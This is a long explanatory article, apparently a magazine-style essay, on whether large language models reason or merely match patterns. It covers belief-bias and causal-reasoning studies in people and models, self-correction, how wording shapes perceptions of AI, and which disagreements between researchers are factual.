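Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of both kinds and gave them to nearly 1,000 people and to five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The models showed belief bias too, and they generally did better on Wason problems with realistic rules, but their mistakes were somewhat different. People tended to pick the two cards that matched the rule, while the models did this less often and more often picked a card like the soda, to which the rule doesn't apply.

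Those models are obsolete, but some newer ones show the same gap between realistic and arbitrary rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) compared rules about what someone must or must not do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine open-weight models tested did better on the rules about what someone must or must not do. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b got 100% of these right and 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Qwen3-32B got 99% and 60%. Fewer than 10% of people solve the arbitrary version, so these models did much better than people on it, though they show the same kind of gap as people do.

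Abe and colleagues also tested whether models choose cards because the cards match words in the rule. If a nurse must wear gloves, the card that could reveal a violation is "no gloves". If a nurse must *not* wear gloves, it is "gloves", which matches the rule's wording. The smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the necessary card 92.5% of the time when it matched the wording and only 47.5% when it didn't. The other three reasoning models chose the necessary card every time.

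*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of human bias. Many textbooks and web pages include these tests, though, so the models may have learned the answers in training.

### Soup on the table

Everyday questions are less likely to have well-known answers. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 questions about simple events, such as glasses falling over and people turning around. Each question had a blank and two options for filling it. Some were about the outcome of an event and others about its cause. They gave the questions to 46 models and 142 people, and each person answered 55.

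One question was "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___", with the options "warmer" and "colder". The soup isn't on the stove, so the intended answer is "colder", but people and models often got it wrong. They did well when they were told that the soup got colder and asked whether it had been on the table or the stove.

People averaged 71%, compared with 50% for guessing, and their answers varied with changes that should have made no difference. When the researchers replaced the soup with coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the replacement was stew.

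The kinds of question that were hard for people were also hard for the models. For each open-weight model, the researchers measured how strongly it favoured the right answer over the wrong one. They averaged this within each of the 11 categories of question, separately for causes and outcomes, and compared the averages with people's accuracy. The correlation was 0.89 for Gemma 4 12B, the model most like people, even though it was right only 61% of the time. The correlation fell to 0.40 for sets of questions that differed in a single object, like the coffee and the stew.

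To check whether inattention explained the human errors, Studdiford and Lupyan ran the test again with 70 new people (49, according to the paper's methods section) and later showed them again the questions they had got wrong. People tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them. The researchers estimated that a wrong first answer made a second wrong answer 3.84 times as likely.

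Consistent answers could also mean that people understood the question differently than the researchers intended. In ordinary conversation, nobody mentions that Ali turned on the stove unless it matters, so a reader may assume that Ali is heating the stew. Hardly anyone believes that a stove warms food on a table across the room, so a result below 1% looks more like a shared interpretation than a failure to reason. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. This explanation works less well for questions about direction. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People got only 58% of questions like this right, compared with 64% when the object was a distant city.

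### Which parts of the model matter

Similar answers can come from different processes, so the researchers examined the models' attention heads, which the paper sometimes calls neurons. They first made six altered versions of each question. Three changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain, and kept the original answer. The other three changed the structure, for example from "north of" to "south of", and had a different answer.

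They then ran a model on the original question, replaced one head's activity with its activity on an altered version, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. A head was content-sensitive if changing the mountain had more effect than changing "south of", and structure-sensitive if changing "south of" had more effect.

Gemma had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads, but activity in the content-sensitive ones better predicted which questions people got right. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also quickly made the model's pattern of answers less like people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads had less effect on the resemblance than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across 15 models.

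This is good evidence about why these models resemble people, but weaker evidence that the structure-sensitive heads matter little for finding the answer. A head that helped equally with every question would raise a model's accuracy without changing which questions were hardest for it, so removing that head could leave the resemblance intact. Studdiford and Lupyan partly answer this objection by showing that removing content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing structure-sensitive ones. But content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them also disrupts the later layers that use their output.

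### Pattern matching as a theory of thought

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. They offer this as an account of how reasoning works, drawing on the social scientist Howard Margolis, who wrote that thinking is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues", and on the psychologist David Rumelhart's research group. In 1986, the group described thinking as the work of a neural network that takes in a whole situation at once and settles on a response.

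Studdiford and Lupyan favour the view that matching is people's normal method, and that it suits everyday life because details usually matter. For example, "Chicago" brings to mind a map on which north is fixed, while "painting" brings to mind a room, where people rarely think about north. Formal logic and arithmetic are hard for people because they require ignoring the details, and people often need diagrams or paper to do them. A common alternative view is that people have an abstract model of how the world works and make mistakes because they lack the time or memory to use it properly.

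The patterns in this theory include knowledge at many levels of abstraction, so pattern matching covers far more than looking up a reply or swapping fragments that have behaved alike. Calling a model a pattern matcher in this sense does not distinguish it from a person. Studdiford and Lupyan do not deny that people and models can also represent the abstract structure of a situation.

### Where the resemblance weakens

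The most accurate models fit the study's conclusion least well. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average, but their answers were less like people's. The researchers suggest that these models had learned, perhaps in their later training, to form abstractions that suit the task. They could not test this because the way they ran the models gave them no access to the models' inner workings. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat, in that it wrote longer chains of thought for questions that people found harder.

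The inference from models to people is also indirect, because nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways a model could acquire human-like content effects. It might copy bad inferences that people wrote down, or it might learn, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true. Only the second would suggest that models and people make these errors for similar reasons.

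People and models answer other questions differently. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou et al., 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on sentences with "if" in four languages. In one example, Mary has said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. The lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got €50. Mary's statement doesn't rule out that he got it for something else, but people answered no to such questions about 88% of the time, because they took "if" to mean "only if".

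In another example, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry. In 57% of their answers to questions like this, people said the pizza is there regardless. About half the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed strict logic in both examples and drew neither conclusion. Another eight read every "if" as "only if", which matches the usual human reading of the lawn example but not the pizza one. Many of the models followed a rule in this experiment, while people relied on context. The study counts the usual human reading as correct, so a model that reasoned flawlessly from the literal words scored badly.

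### "People fail too"

These studies give defenders of the models an argument:

1. Irrelevant content affects people's answers.
2. People reason.
3. Therefore, a system may reason even though irrelevant content affects its answers.

The argument is sound, though limited. A critic who cites the kiwi problem as proof that a model cannot reason would have to conclude that Wason's students could not reason either. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

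It doesn't follow that the models reason. A program that fills in templates also makes errors when the content changes, and those errors aren't evidence that it reasons. The second premise is also about people in general, and someone who reasons well on other occasions may answer "warmer" after a second's thought without having reasoned about that question.

The argument works only for failures that people share. It doesn't cover the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, which people could still solve. A defender needs a different reply for those puzzles, such as that a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Millière and Buckner accept this as a general point about models.

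### Noticing a mistake

Critics can also reply that people are able to notice and correct their errors. Studdiford and Lupyan agree that someone who loses track of where the painting is can reconsider and see the mistake.

Effort helps people, though less reliably than this reply suggests. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on a Wason problem, did better than chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary. Discussion can help much more. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites a study in which about 9% of people solved the Wason task alone and 70% of answers were right after group discussion.

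A study of 239 Argentinian students tested how group discussion affects belief bias. Groups judged more arguments correctly overall, averaging 6.07 out of 8, against 5.70 for students working alone. But discussion made the classic error of accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion more common. On the two arguments of this kind, groups averaged 0.99 correct and students working alone averaged 1.22.

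For models, the counterpart to taking more time is writing out steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured belief bias on a scale from 0 (a conclusion's believability makes no difference) to 1 (it decides everything). With written steps, the score fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. Inside the models, the directions that represented "valid" and "believable" were similar, and pushing a model's activity along one changed its judgments about the other.

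Other results are less encouraging. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' written steps often justified the biased answer, though the researchers cut the steps off at 512 tokens. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that don't reason at length, and found no sign that the reasoning models were less biased. That test had only 30 items, and most of the models' errors went in the opposite direction from people's.

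Writing out steps may only prevent mistakes, however, and the critics' reply is about catching mistakes already made. The open reasoning models of 2025 did this poorly. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them on mathematics problems and found that when they reconsidered their first answer, they mostly confirmed it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them, and all five had been wrong only in format. Another model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

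In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ recognised flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when QwQ had written it. People may succeed at the Wason task in groups for a similar reason, if they find it easier to see what is wrong with somebody else's answer.

Prompting a model to look again doesn't always work either. When researchers told models there was an error, some fixed it, some refused, and some made what *FoE* (2026) calls a "fake correction". But training and tools can help. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training models on their own critiques made them better at correcting themselves, though very small models benefited little. And o4-mini corrected its plan for the river-crossing puzzle when it could run code.

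These studies of self-correction used mathematics and riddles, while the studies of people used cards and syllogisms. None of them gave people and today's leading models the same problems and the same chance to reconsider their answers, so it is still unclear whether people are better than these models at catching their own mistakes.

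## What each word leads people to expect

Someone who can reason through an arithmetic problem can usually do the same with new numbers, show the steps, and find the mistake if the answer is wrong. In people these abilities tend to come together, so saying that a model reasons suggests that it has them all. "Pattern matching", especially after "just" or "merely", suggests that the model copies, fails on anything unfamiliar, and won't improve much with further training.

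Neither set of expectations follows from what the words mean. Chang and colleagues trained a small network on random tables, and it answered thousands of new questions purely by swapping fragments, so a pattern matcher doesn't have to copy. On Buckner's account, a lion can reason about where to hunt a giraffe even though it can't show anyone its steps.

### One test record, two readers

Suppose a model writes out its working and correctly answers 180 of 200 arithmetic word problems, each taking about five steps. Ana and Ben both see this record, but a colleague has told Ana that the model reasons and Ben that it only matches patterns. If they rely on the usual connotations, they might predict the following.

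| | Ana ("it reasons") | Ben ("it matches patterns") |
|---|---|---|
| The same problems, reworded | About 90% again, because the logic is the same | A sharp drop, because the wording is unfamiliar |
| Problems with 20 steps | A little under 90%, because the method is the same | Close to zero, because long problems are rare in the training data |
| Questions about contract law | Good answers, because reasoning carries over | Poor answers, unless the training data contain similar questions |
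| The model's explanations | A report of how it found the answer | Decoration in the style of a worked solution |

Test results don't support either column. When Mirzadeh and colleagues reworded problems in earlier tests, Gemma 2 9B lost about eight percentage points and GPT-4o almost nothing, so Ben would have been roughly right only about Gemma 2 9B, and Ana only about GPT-4o.

Ana and Ben could make a better estimate for the longer problems without any label, using the same arithmetic as for the Tower of Hanoi. If the error rate per step is constant, 90% accuracy on five-step problems means 0.9⁴, or about 66%, on 20-step problems. That is well below what Ana expects and far above what Ben expects. It may be too high if the error rate rises with length, which they could check by testing the model on 10-step problems.

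The record contains nothing about contract law, so expectations about it come from the label alone. Ana's mistake could be the more serious one, because a client may not discover a wrong reading of a contract for years, while a wrong sum is easy to catch. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to get the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust it, including in fields where answers are hard to verify.

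Ana and Ben are both partly wrong about the explanations. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that the way a reasoning model's steps depend on one another differs substantially from what readers assume. Ana could therefore follow the working closely and still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. But the study also notes that models are more accurate with this text than without it, which is hard to reconcile with Ben's view that the text is decoration.

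### Wishful mnemonics

The worry that a name can mislead is much older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about the names that AI researchers gave to parts of their programs, calling them "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that helps a programmer remember what a piece of code is for.

McDermott's example is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The program would run the same way if the loop had any other name, but readers and the researcher may assume that it understands something. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

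Quanta Magazine's essay applies the warning to "reasoning models", "chains of thought" and "thinking tokens". Under McDermott's rule, a company would say that its model writes G0034 before answering and that G0034 raises its math scores. Anyone who wanted to call G0034 reasoning would then have to argue that it is.

The essay accepts that people need some word for what large language models do, and compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. But "horsepower" is harmless because engineers have defined it as a fixed amount of power and can measure it. There is no agreed measure of reasoning, so people who hear the word have to rely on what they know about human reasoning.

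### Shanahan's advice

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more tolerant of everyday shorthand. He sees no harm in saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody will ask the watch to do better next time. The shorthand is riskier with language models because they behave so much like people. He advises users and developers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work, and he asks researchers to be especially careful when they talk to policymakers and the media.

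Shanahan says that someone who gives a model the text "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of publicly available text, though they may think they are asking it to make a deduction.

Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system has no beliefs in the full sense, because it can't check what it says against the world. This argument doesn't work for reasoning, since a logical step is valid whatever the words refer to, as in the example of Tom the borp. He therefore finds it harder to settle whether models reason than whether they have beliefs.

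He questions whether we can trust a language model's apparent reasoning. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, produces valid steps because its calculations follow the structure of the logic. A language model might produce the same steps by imitating arguments in its training data, with no guarantee that the next step will be valid. He recommends discretion in calling this reasoning until someone finds a mechanism inside the model that follows logic faithfully.

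### Can a deflating word mislead too?

McDermott was criticizing names that overstate what a program does, but his objection also applies to names that understate it. A researcher who calls the main loop MATCH-PATTERN has assumed what the loop does, just as one who calls it UNDERSTAND has. If the loop carries out a general procedure, the name MATCH-PATTERN makes people less likely to look for it.

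The most careful users of deflating terms like "pattern completion" mean a more capable process than a casual listener may expect. Shanahan uses that term for what a model does with a few worked examples. Given "brink, brank → brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy → spluffy", a model should complete "crick, crack →" with "cruck". Because the words are made up, the model can't be looking up the answer. Shanahan says that cutting and pasting fragments of training text could not solve unfamiliar reasoning problems, and he thinks a large enough model could acquire a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan go further and suggest that pattern matching is "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism" in people or in models.

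People who expect too much of a model may rely on a wrong answer, while those who expect too little may not prepare for what it can do. For example, a teacher who believes that chatbots only copy might write a new homework problem and assume that students can't use a chatbot to solve it.

### Do different words change people's minds?

Experiments on whether these words change what people believe have had mixed results.

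*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) found the clearest effects. In its first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated the system it referred to without being given a description of it. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how capable and 14% in how humanlike. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average capability rating was 4.01 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model".

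The same people then judged how well the system would do compared with a human on 13 tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference to these judgments, which are closer to what Ana and Ben had to predict. The largest estimated gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human".

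In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences in which a manager or a system makes a decision about a worker called Chris. The researchers used six terms for the system. Across these terms, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 out of 7 when the system judged Chris's phone calls with customers, and from 4.60 to 5.28 when it assigned him maintenance work in a factory. People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" most for judging calls and least for assigning maintenance, so grander names did not consistently increase trust. The task mattered more than the term, since even the least trusted term for maintenance scored higher than the most trusted one for judging calls.

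The abstract of *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 552 people, also reports that wording affected people's anxiety about AI and that they viewed computers more positively than robots and new technologies.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) varied the description of what a system does, whereas those studies varied its name. One of the researchers was Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two drones, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in humanlike language and one without it. In each pair a participant saw, one product, chosen at random, had its humanlike pitch and the other had its pitch without such language.

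Humanlike language had a tiny overall effect on which products 954 people said they would trust for their own use. They chose the product with the humanlike pitch 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a 51% share that chance could easily produce (p = 0.14). Pitches that described the product as a thinker, with verbs such as "know" and "decide", had a small advantage (p = 0.02), but only because of the first of two rounds, in which people chose them 56.5% of the time. In the second round, the researchers used the same kind of language for different products, and people chose those pitches 49.8% of the time. The first-round products kept their advantage when the researchers gave them another kind of humanlike language, so the effect may have had more to do with the products than with the verbs.

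### The 2026 experiment

The largest and most recent test of longer texts is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which recruited people in the United States with no background in computer science. Each of four groups read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, described in either humanlike or neutral terms. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much their answers changed. These four groups had 718 people after the researchers excluded those who failed a reading test. A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about severe dangers from AI.

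The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will match doctors and teachers. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data would be if the wording had an effect with how likely they would be if it had none. They counted a factor above 3 in either direction as evidence for or against an effect. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of about 4 to 9. The result was inconclusive for whether AI will match teachers.

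One possible explanation is that nobody changes their mind after a single reading session. This is less likely because the fifth group's average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Among those who read about language models, the average rose by 0.13 points whichever version they read. The articles' content mattered a good deal more than whether they used humanlike language.

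The evidence is weaker for language models alone, where seven outcomes favoured no effect and six were inconclusive. When the researchers recalculated assuming effects half as large, only two of those seven outcomes still had a factor above 3. The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Hou and colleagues add that repeated exposure over months or years might matter even if one session doesn't.

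The studies' results may differ because the name of a thing ("robot", "statistical model") brings to mind a particular kind of machine, while a verb such as "decide" changes little once people know what the product is for. It seems less likely that a word matters mainly when people have little else to go on. Langer and colleagues did find their strongest effects when people saw a bare term, and they expected that more information about a system would weaken them. But the wording of the pitches that Inie and colleagues wrote made almost no difference overall, even though the pitches were under 80 words long. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

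### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments compared "reasoning" with "pattern matching". Hou and colleagues came closest, because one of their articles was OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model. In the humanlike version, the models "can reason through complex tasks", while in the neutral version, the developers have optimised them to provide "suggestions and solutions for complex tasks". Another article describes models that had memorised some sums. The humanlike version says that they "could not reason through new ones", and the neutral version says only that they did not output correct answers for new cases.

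However, the neutral version still mentions "multi-step reasoning tasks" and "enhanced reasoning functions", and the humanlike version also refers to patterns. Both groups took the same reading test, and the correct answer to one question was that the new models had introduced "an in-depth reasoning process". So both groups read about both ideas, and neither read that the models were "just" matching patterns.

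The questions were also poorly suited to measuring what people expect of a model. Someone could decide that a model reasons, and expect it to cope with reworded problems, without changing their mind about whether AI is good for society. A direct test would show two groups the same test record, described as "pattern matching" to one and "reasoning" to the other, and ask them to predict scores, as Ana and Ben did. If people's predictions typically varied by about 20 percentage points, 250 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of five points between the groups' average predictions.

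### Effects on researchers

Researchers know far more about the models than the public does, but their choice of words may affect which experiments they run and when they stop looking for explanations.

A researcher who thinks of the written steps as reasoning will naturally study their meaning and try to make them clearer. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that taking that meaning seriously was a "rabbit hole", comparable to belief in the ether. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for AI, made the point more mildly: "We may be leaving some opportunities unexplored." A researcher who wants readable steps is unlikely to find text that makes no sense to people but improves the answers more, if any exists.

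Describing a model as "pattern matching" can also lead people to stop investigating too early. Someone who expects pattern matching will reword a problem, see the score fall and take this as confirmation. Długosz and colleagues looked more closely and found signs of two different faults, one in arithmetic and one in keeping track of quantities. These have different remedies, and calling both "pattern matching" would have obscured the difference.

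Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Researchers can test for that reliability whichever word they prefer.

The words researchers use with participants can also change a study's conclusions. The scenarios about Chris came from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, which found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an "algorithm" that assigned maintenance work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". But participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence", an "automated system", a "sophisticated statistical model" or an "algorithm", Lee's own term. Each group had only about 45 people, so some of the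 differences between terms may be due to chance, particularly since Langer and colleagues did not reproduce Lee's result with the term she had used. Still, a team that had used only one term would not have known that others gave different results.

No comparable experiment has tested how researchers' vocabulary affects their own thinking. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI. Langer and colleagues say that experts might react less to different terms because they know that some are interchangeable, or might react more because they notice the differences.

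### How the predictions turned out

If the labels mislead people, past predictions might show it. Clear examples are hard to find, because most people who use either label describe existing models and don't predict what later ones will do. Three statements with known dates come close.

In early 2023, Shanahan explained that models sometimes solved reasoning problems because published text contains many such problems with correct answers, so a correct answer can be "a likely collective human response". That was a reasonable account of the models of the time. Anyone who took it as a limit on what models could do would have expected them to fail on problems that no human had solved. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 showed that this expectation was wrong.

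Shanahan set no such limit. He asked whether larger models might come to match a theorem prover and answered "Maybe". He then asked whether anyone could trust them without knowing how they worked inside. People can trust a model's proofs without knowing that. The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof did not need to know how the model had found it.

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning models in September 2024, it said they would be useful for hard problems in science, coding and mathematics. This has held up very well in mathematics and coding. The company also said the models learned to recognise their mistakes. The evidence for that is more mixed, since the open reasoning models that researchers examined in 2025 mostly confirmed their first answers when rechecking them. Those were other developers' models, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about its own.

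In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded from tests on long puzzles that reasoning models hit a limit, and called their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. Soon afterwards, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both critics of current AI, as saying that even very successful mathematicians might list such a medal on their CVs for life. The paper's title encouraged the broader expectation that such models would do badly at hard mathematics, which the Olympiad results refuted. Those results are consistent with the puzzle scores, because writing a short proof is a different task from listing a thousand moves without an error.

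None of this shows that a label caused a mistake. The Apple team argued from puzzle scores and OpenAI from its own tests, and both might have reached the same conclusions using different words. People can also use a deflating label without expecting models to stay limited. Kambhampati describes what models do as approximate retrieval, but his account includes a reason for them to keep improving at mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and the results can be used for training.

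Early claims that models reason are also hard to judge. Someone who said in 2022 that language models could reason may have been wrong about the models they were describing but right about those of 2026. Kambhampati complains of a mindset in which researchers claim an ability "because eventually that might become true anyway".

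## Which disagreements are about words and which about facts

If both labels can mislead, we could drop them and see what is left to argue about. The usual example of an argument that disappears this way comes from the philosopher William James, who in 1907 described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Nothing is left to settle after that, because everyone already agreed about where the man and the squirrel were.

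Millière and Buckner suspect that disputes of this kind muddle the debate over whether language models reason.

### Banning the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers retells James's story in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. James could distinguish two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers recommends a method that doesn't need definitions:

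1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that agreeing about it would help them agree about the rest.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not only about the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

The result of banning a word can differ between pairs of people, because different pairs may argue over the same sentence for different reasons. The test also doesn't work for words that are too basic to replace. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave its speakers unable to state even a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare.

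### Kambhampati and Bubeck without the words

Subbarao Kambhampati and Sébastien Bubeck agree that the models solve hard problems. When Quanta Magazine asked Kambhampati about the unit distance proof, he said, "We are in wondrous times." But Bubeck says that OpenAI's model reasons like a human, while Kambhampati calls what such models do approximate retrieval. One way to test whether they disagree about facts or only about words is to ask what they would still disagree about if neither could use "reasoning", "thinking", "retrieval" or "pattern matching".

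Kambhampati and Bubeck still disagree. Kambhampati says that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm" for a task, and he doubts that their written steps describe how they get their answers. Bubeck says that the chain of thought shows how the model found its proof. An experiment could show that either man is wrong, so their dispute is at least partly about facts.

Another part of the disagreement is about what deserves attention, which is neither a question about the meaning of a word nor one that testing a model could settle. Bubeck finds it "more productive to talk about what they can do" than to discuss why models can do it. Kambhampati replies that a "fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory".

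At least four factual questions survive the ban:

- How far does a model's success extend beyond its training data?
- Does it apply one general procedure to a task, or many local ones?
- Does the content of the written steps cause the answer?
- How reliable is the model where nobody can check its answers?

Neither man has given a detailed answer to all four, so the predictions below are what their general views suggest.

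### Beyond the training data

Kambhampati thinks training enables a model to follow a procedure only so far, a limit he calls the "inference horizon". He thinks the long puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used exposed this limit, and that newer models have pushed it further out, though unevenly. A developer that knows its own training data could test this by making a puzzle much longer than any example in the data. The result would favour Bubeck if accuracy fell only as fast as expected from ordinary slips. It would favour Kambhampati if accuracy collapsed just past the longest training examples and the point of collapse moved only when the developer added longer ones.

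A problem's difficulty doesn't determine how far it is from the training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on a million randomly scrambled boards of the 15 puzzle, along with their solutions. In this puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The network then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It can't have done this by retrieving stored solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board one move from being solved, and gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

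Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The training data for Bhatia's network included the last move of a million solutions, but almost certainly no puzzle that started one move from the solution. The network was trained only on this puzzle, so its failure is not evidence that leading models fail the same way. But it suggests that very easy problems of a kind people hardly ever write down would be a better test of those models than another famous theorem. Bubeck should expect the leading models to solve such problems. If they failed at these while solving harder, more common ones, Kambhampati's account would look more plausible.

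In mathematics, people have also tried to describe the limit by type of problem. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He argued that the models could not yet be better than people at every kind of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced a flood of results. He considered whether they are especially good at counterexamples, but found that category hard to define.

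His example is Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. We could restate it as a counterexample to the claim that there is always a larger odd number that is *not* the sum of three primes, since Vinogradov showed that there are none past a certain point. Nobody would normally call this a counterexample, so anyone who predicts that models will succeed only at counterexamples needs to say in advance what counts as one.

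### One procedure or many

If a model has one general procedure for a task, it should use the same parts of the network whatever the subject matter, and its errors should not be concentrated in rare cases. Such results would favour Bubeck's view. Kambhampati's view would gain support if the model used different parts of the network for different cases and made errors wherever training examples were scarce. A real network can show some of both patterns.

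In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers on a two-stage calculation that starts with an odd number. Each round of the first stage multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and halves the result, and the rounds repeat until the number is even. The second stage halves it until it is odd again. For example, three rounds of the first stage turn 7 into 11, then 17, then 26, and one round of the second gives the answer, 13. The transformers had to give the answer without writing any steps.

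The researchers trained 56 networks, each reading and writing numbers in a different base, on about 300 million random examples. The best network got 99.7% of new numbers right. The number of rounds in each stage depends on the last digits of the starting number in binary (base 2). Each network was almost always right on numbers with some binary endings and right less than 1% of the time on the others. All the networks learned the endings in the same order during training.

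In more than 90% of failures, the network did the arithmetic correctly but for the wrong number of rounds. It tended to use the largest number of rounds it had learned. Long calculations are rare in random data. Half of all odd numbers need only one round of the first stage, and only one in 512 needs ten or more.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learned deep mathematical properties of the problem and did not rely on shortcuts. That fairly describes the arithmetic, but the networks seem to have combined a general way of calculating with something like a table for when to stop. A person who understood the instructions would continue as long as the number stayed odd, without having to learn each possible number of rounds separately. The question of whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns therefore needs a separate answer for each part of a task.

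### Whether the steps do the work

Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the written tokens help the model by acting as a scaffold. They doubt that the steps lead logically to the solution, but their main argument isn't about whether the steps are humanlike, which they consider hard to define precisely.

OpenAI could test this on the unit distance proof, because it has the original chain of thought. Its researchers could replace an important intermediate result with a false one and let the model continue. If the model followed the false result to its consequences, or noticed the error and repaired it, that would favour Bubeck's view. If it produced the same proof anyway, or did equally well with irrelevant text in place of the steps, that would favour Kambhampati's.

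Enterprise AI World's *LLMs Do Not Reason Like Humans, But They Can Deliver Reasoning-Like Performance* describes a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which telling a reasoning model to skip its long chain of thought could improve its results on several difficult tasks. This is some evidence that the model didn't need the long chain of thought for those tasks, though results may differ on others. A model that skips it can still work through a problem in the solution it shows the user.

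### Where nobody can check

Melanie Mitchell compares large language models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows what statistical associations AlphaFold relies on, but they seem to work. Biologists can check its predictions against measured structures, while a client with a legal question often has nothing similar to check a language model's answer against.

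If progress in mathematics and code comes from training on checkable answers, as Kambhampati thinks, progress should be slower in other fields. Researchers could test this with questions whose answers will become known later, such as how a court will rule in a pending contract case. If newer models were much better than older ones at mathematics but hardly better at predicting rulings, that would support his view. Similar progress in both would suggest that what models learn from checkable problems carries over to other fields, as Bubeck's view implies.

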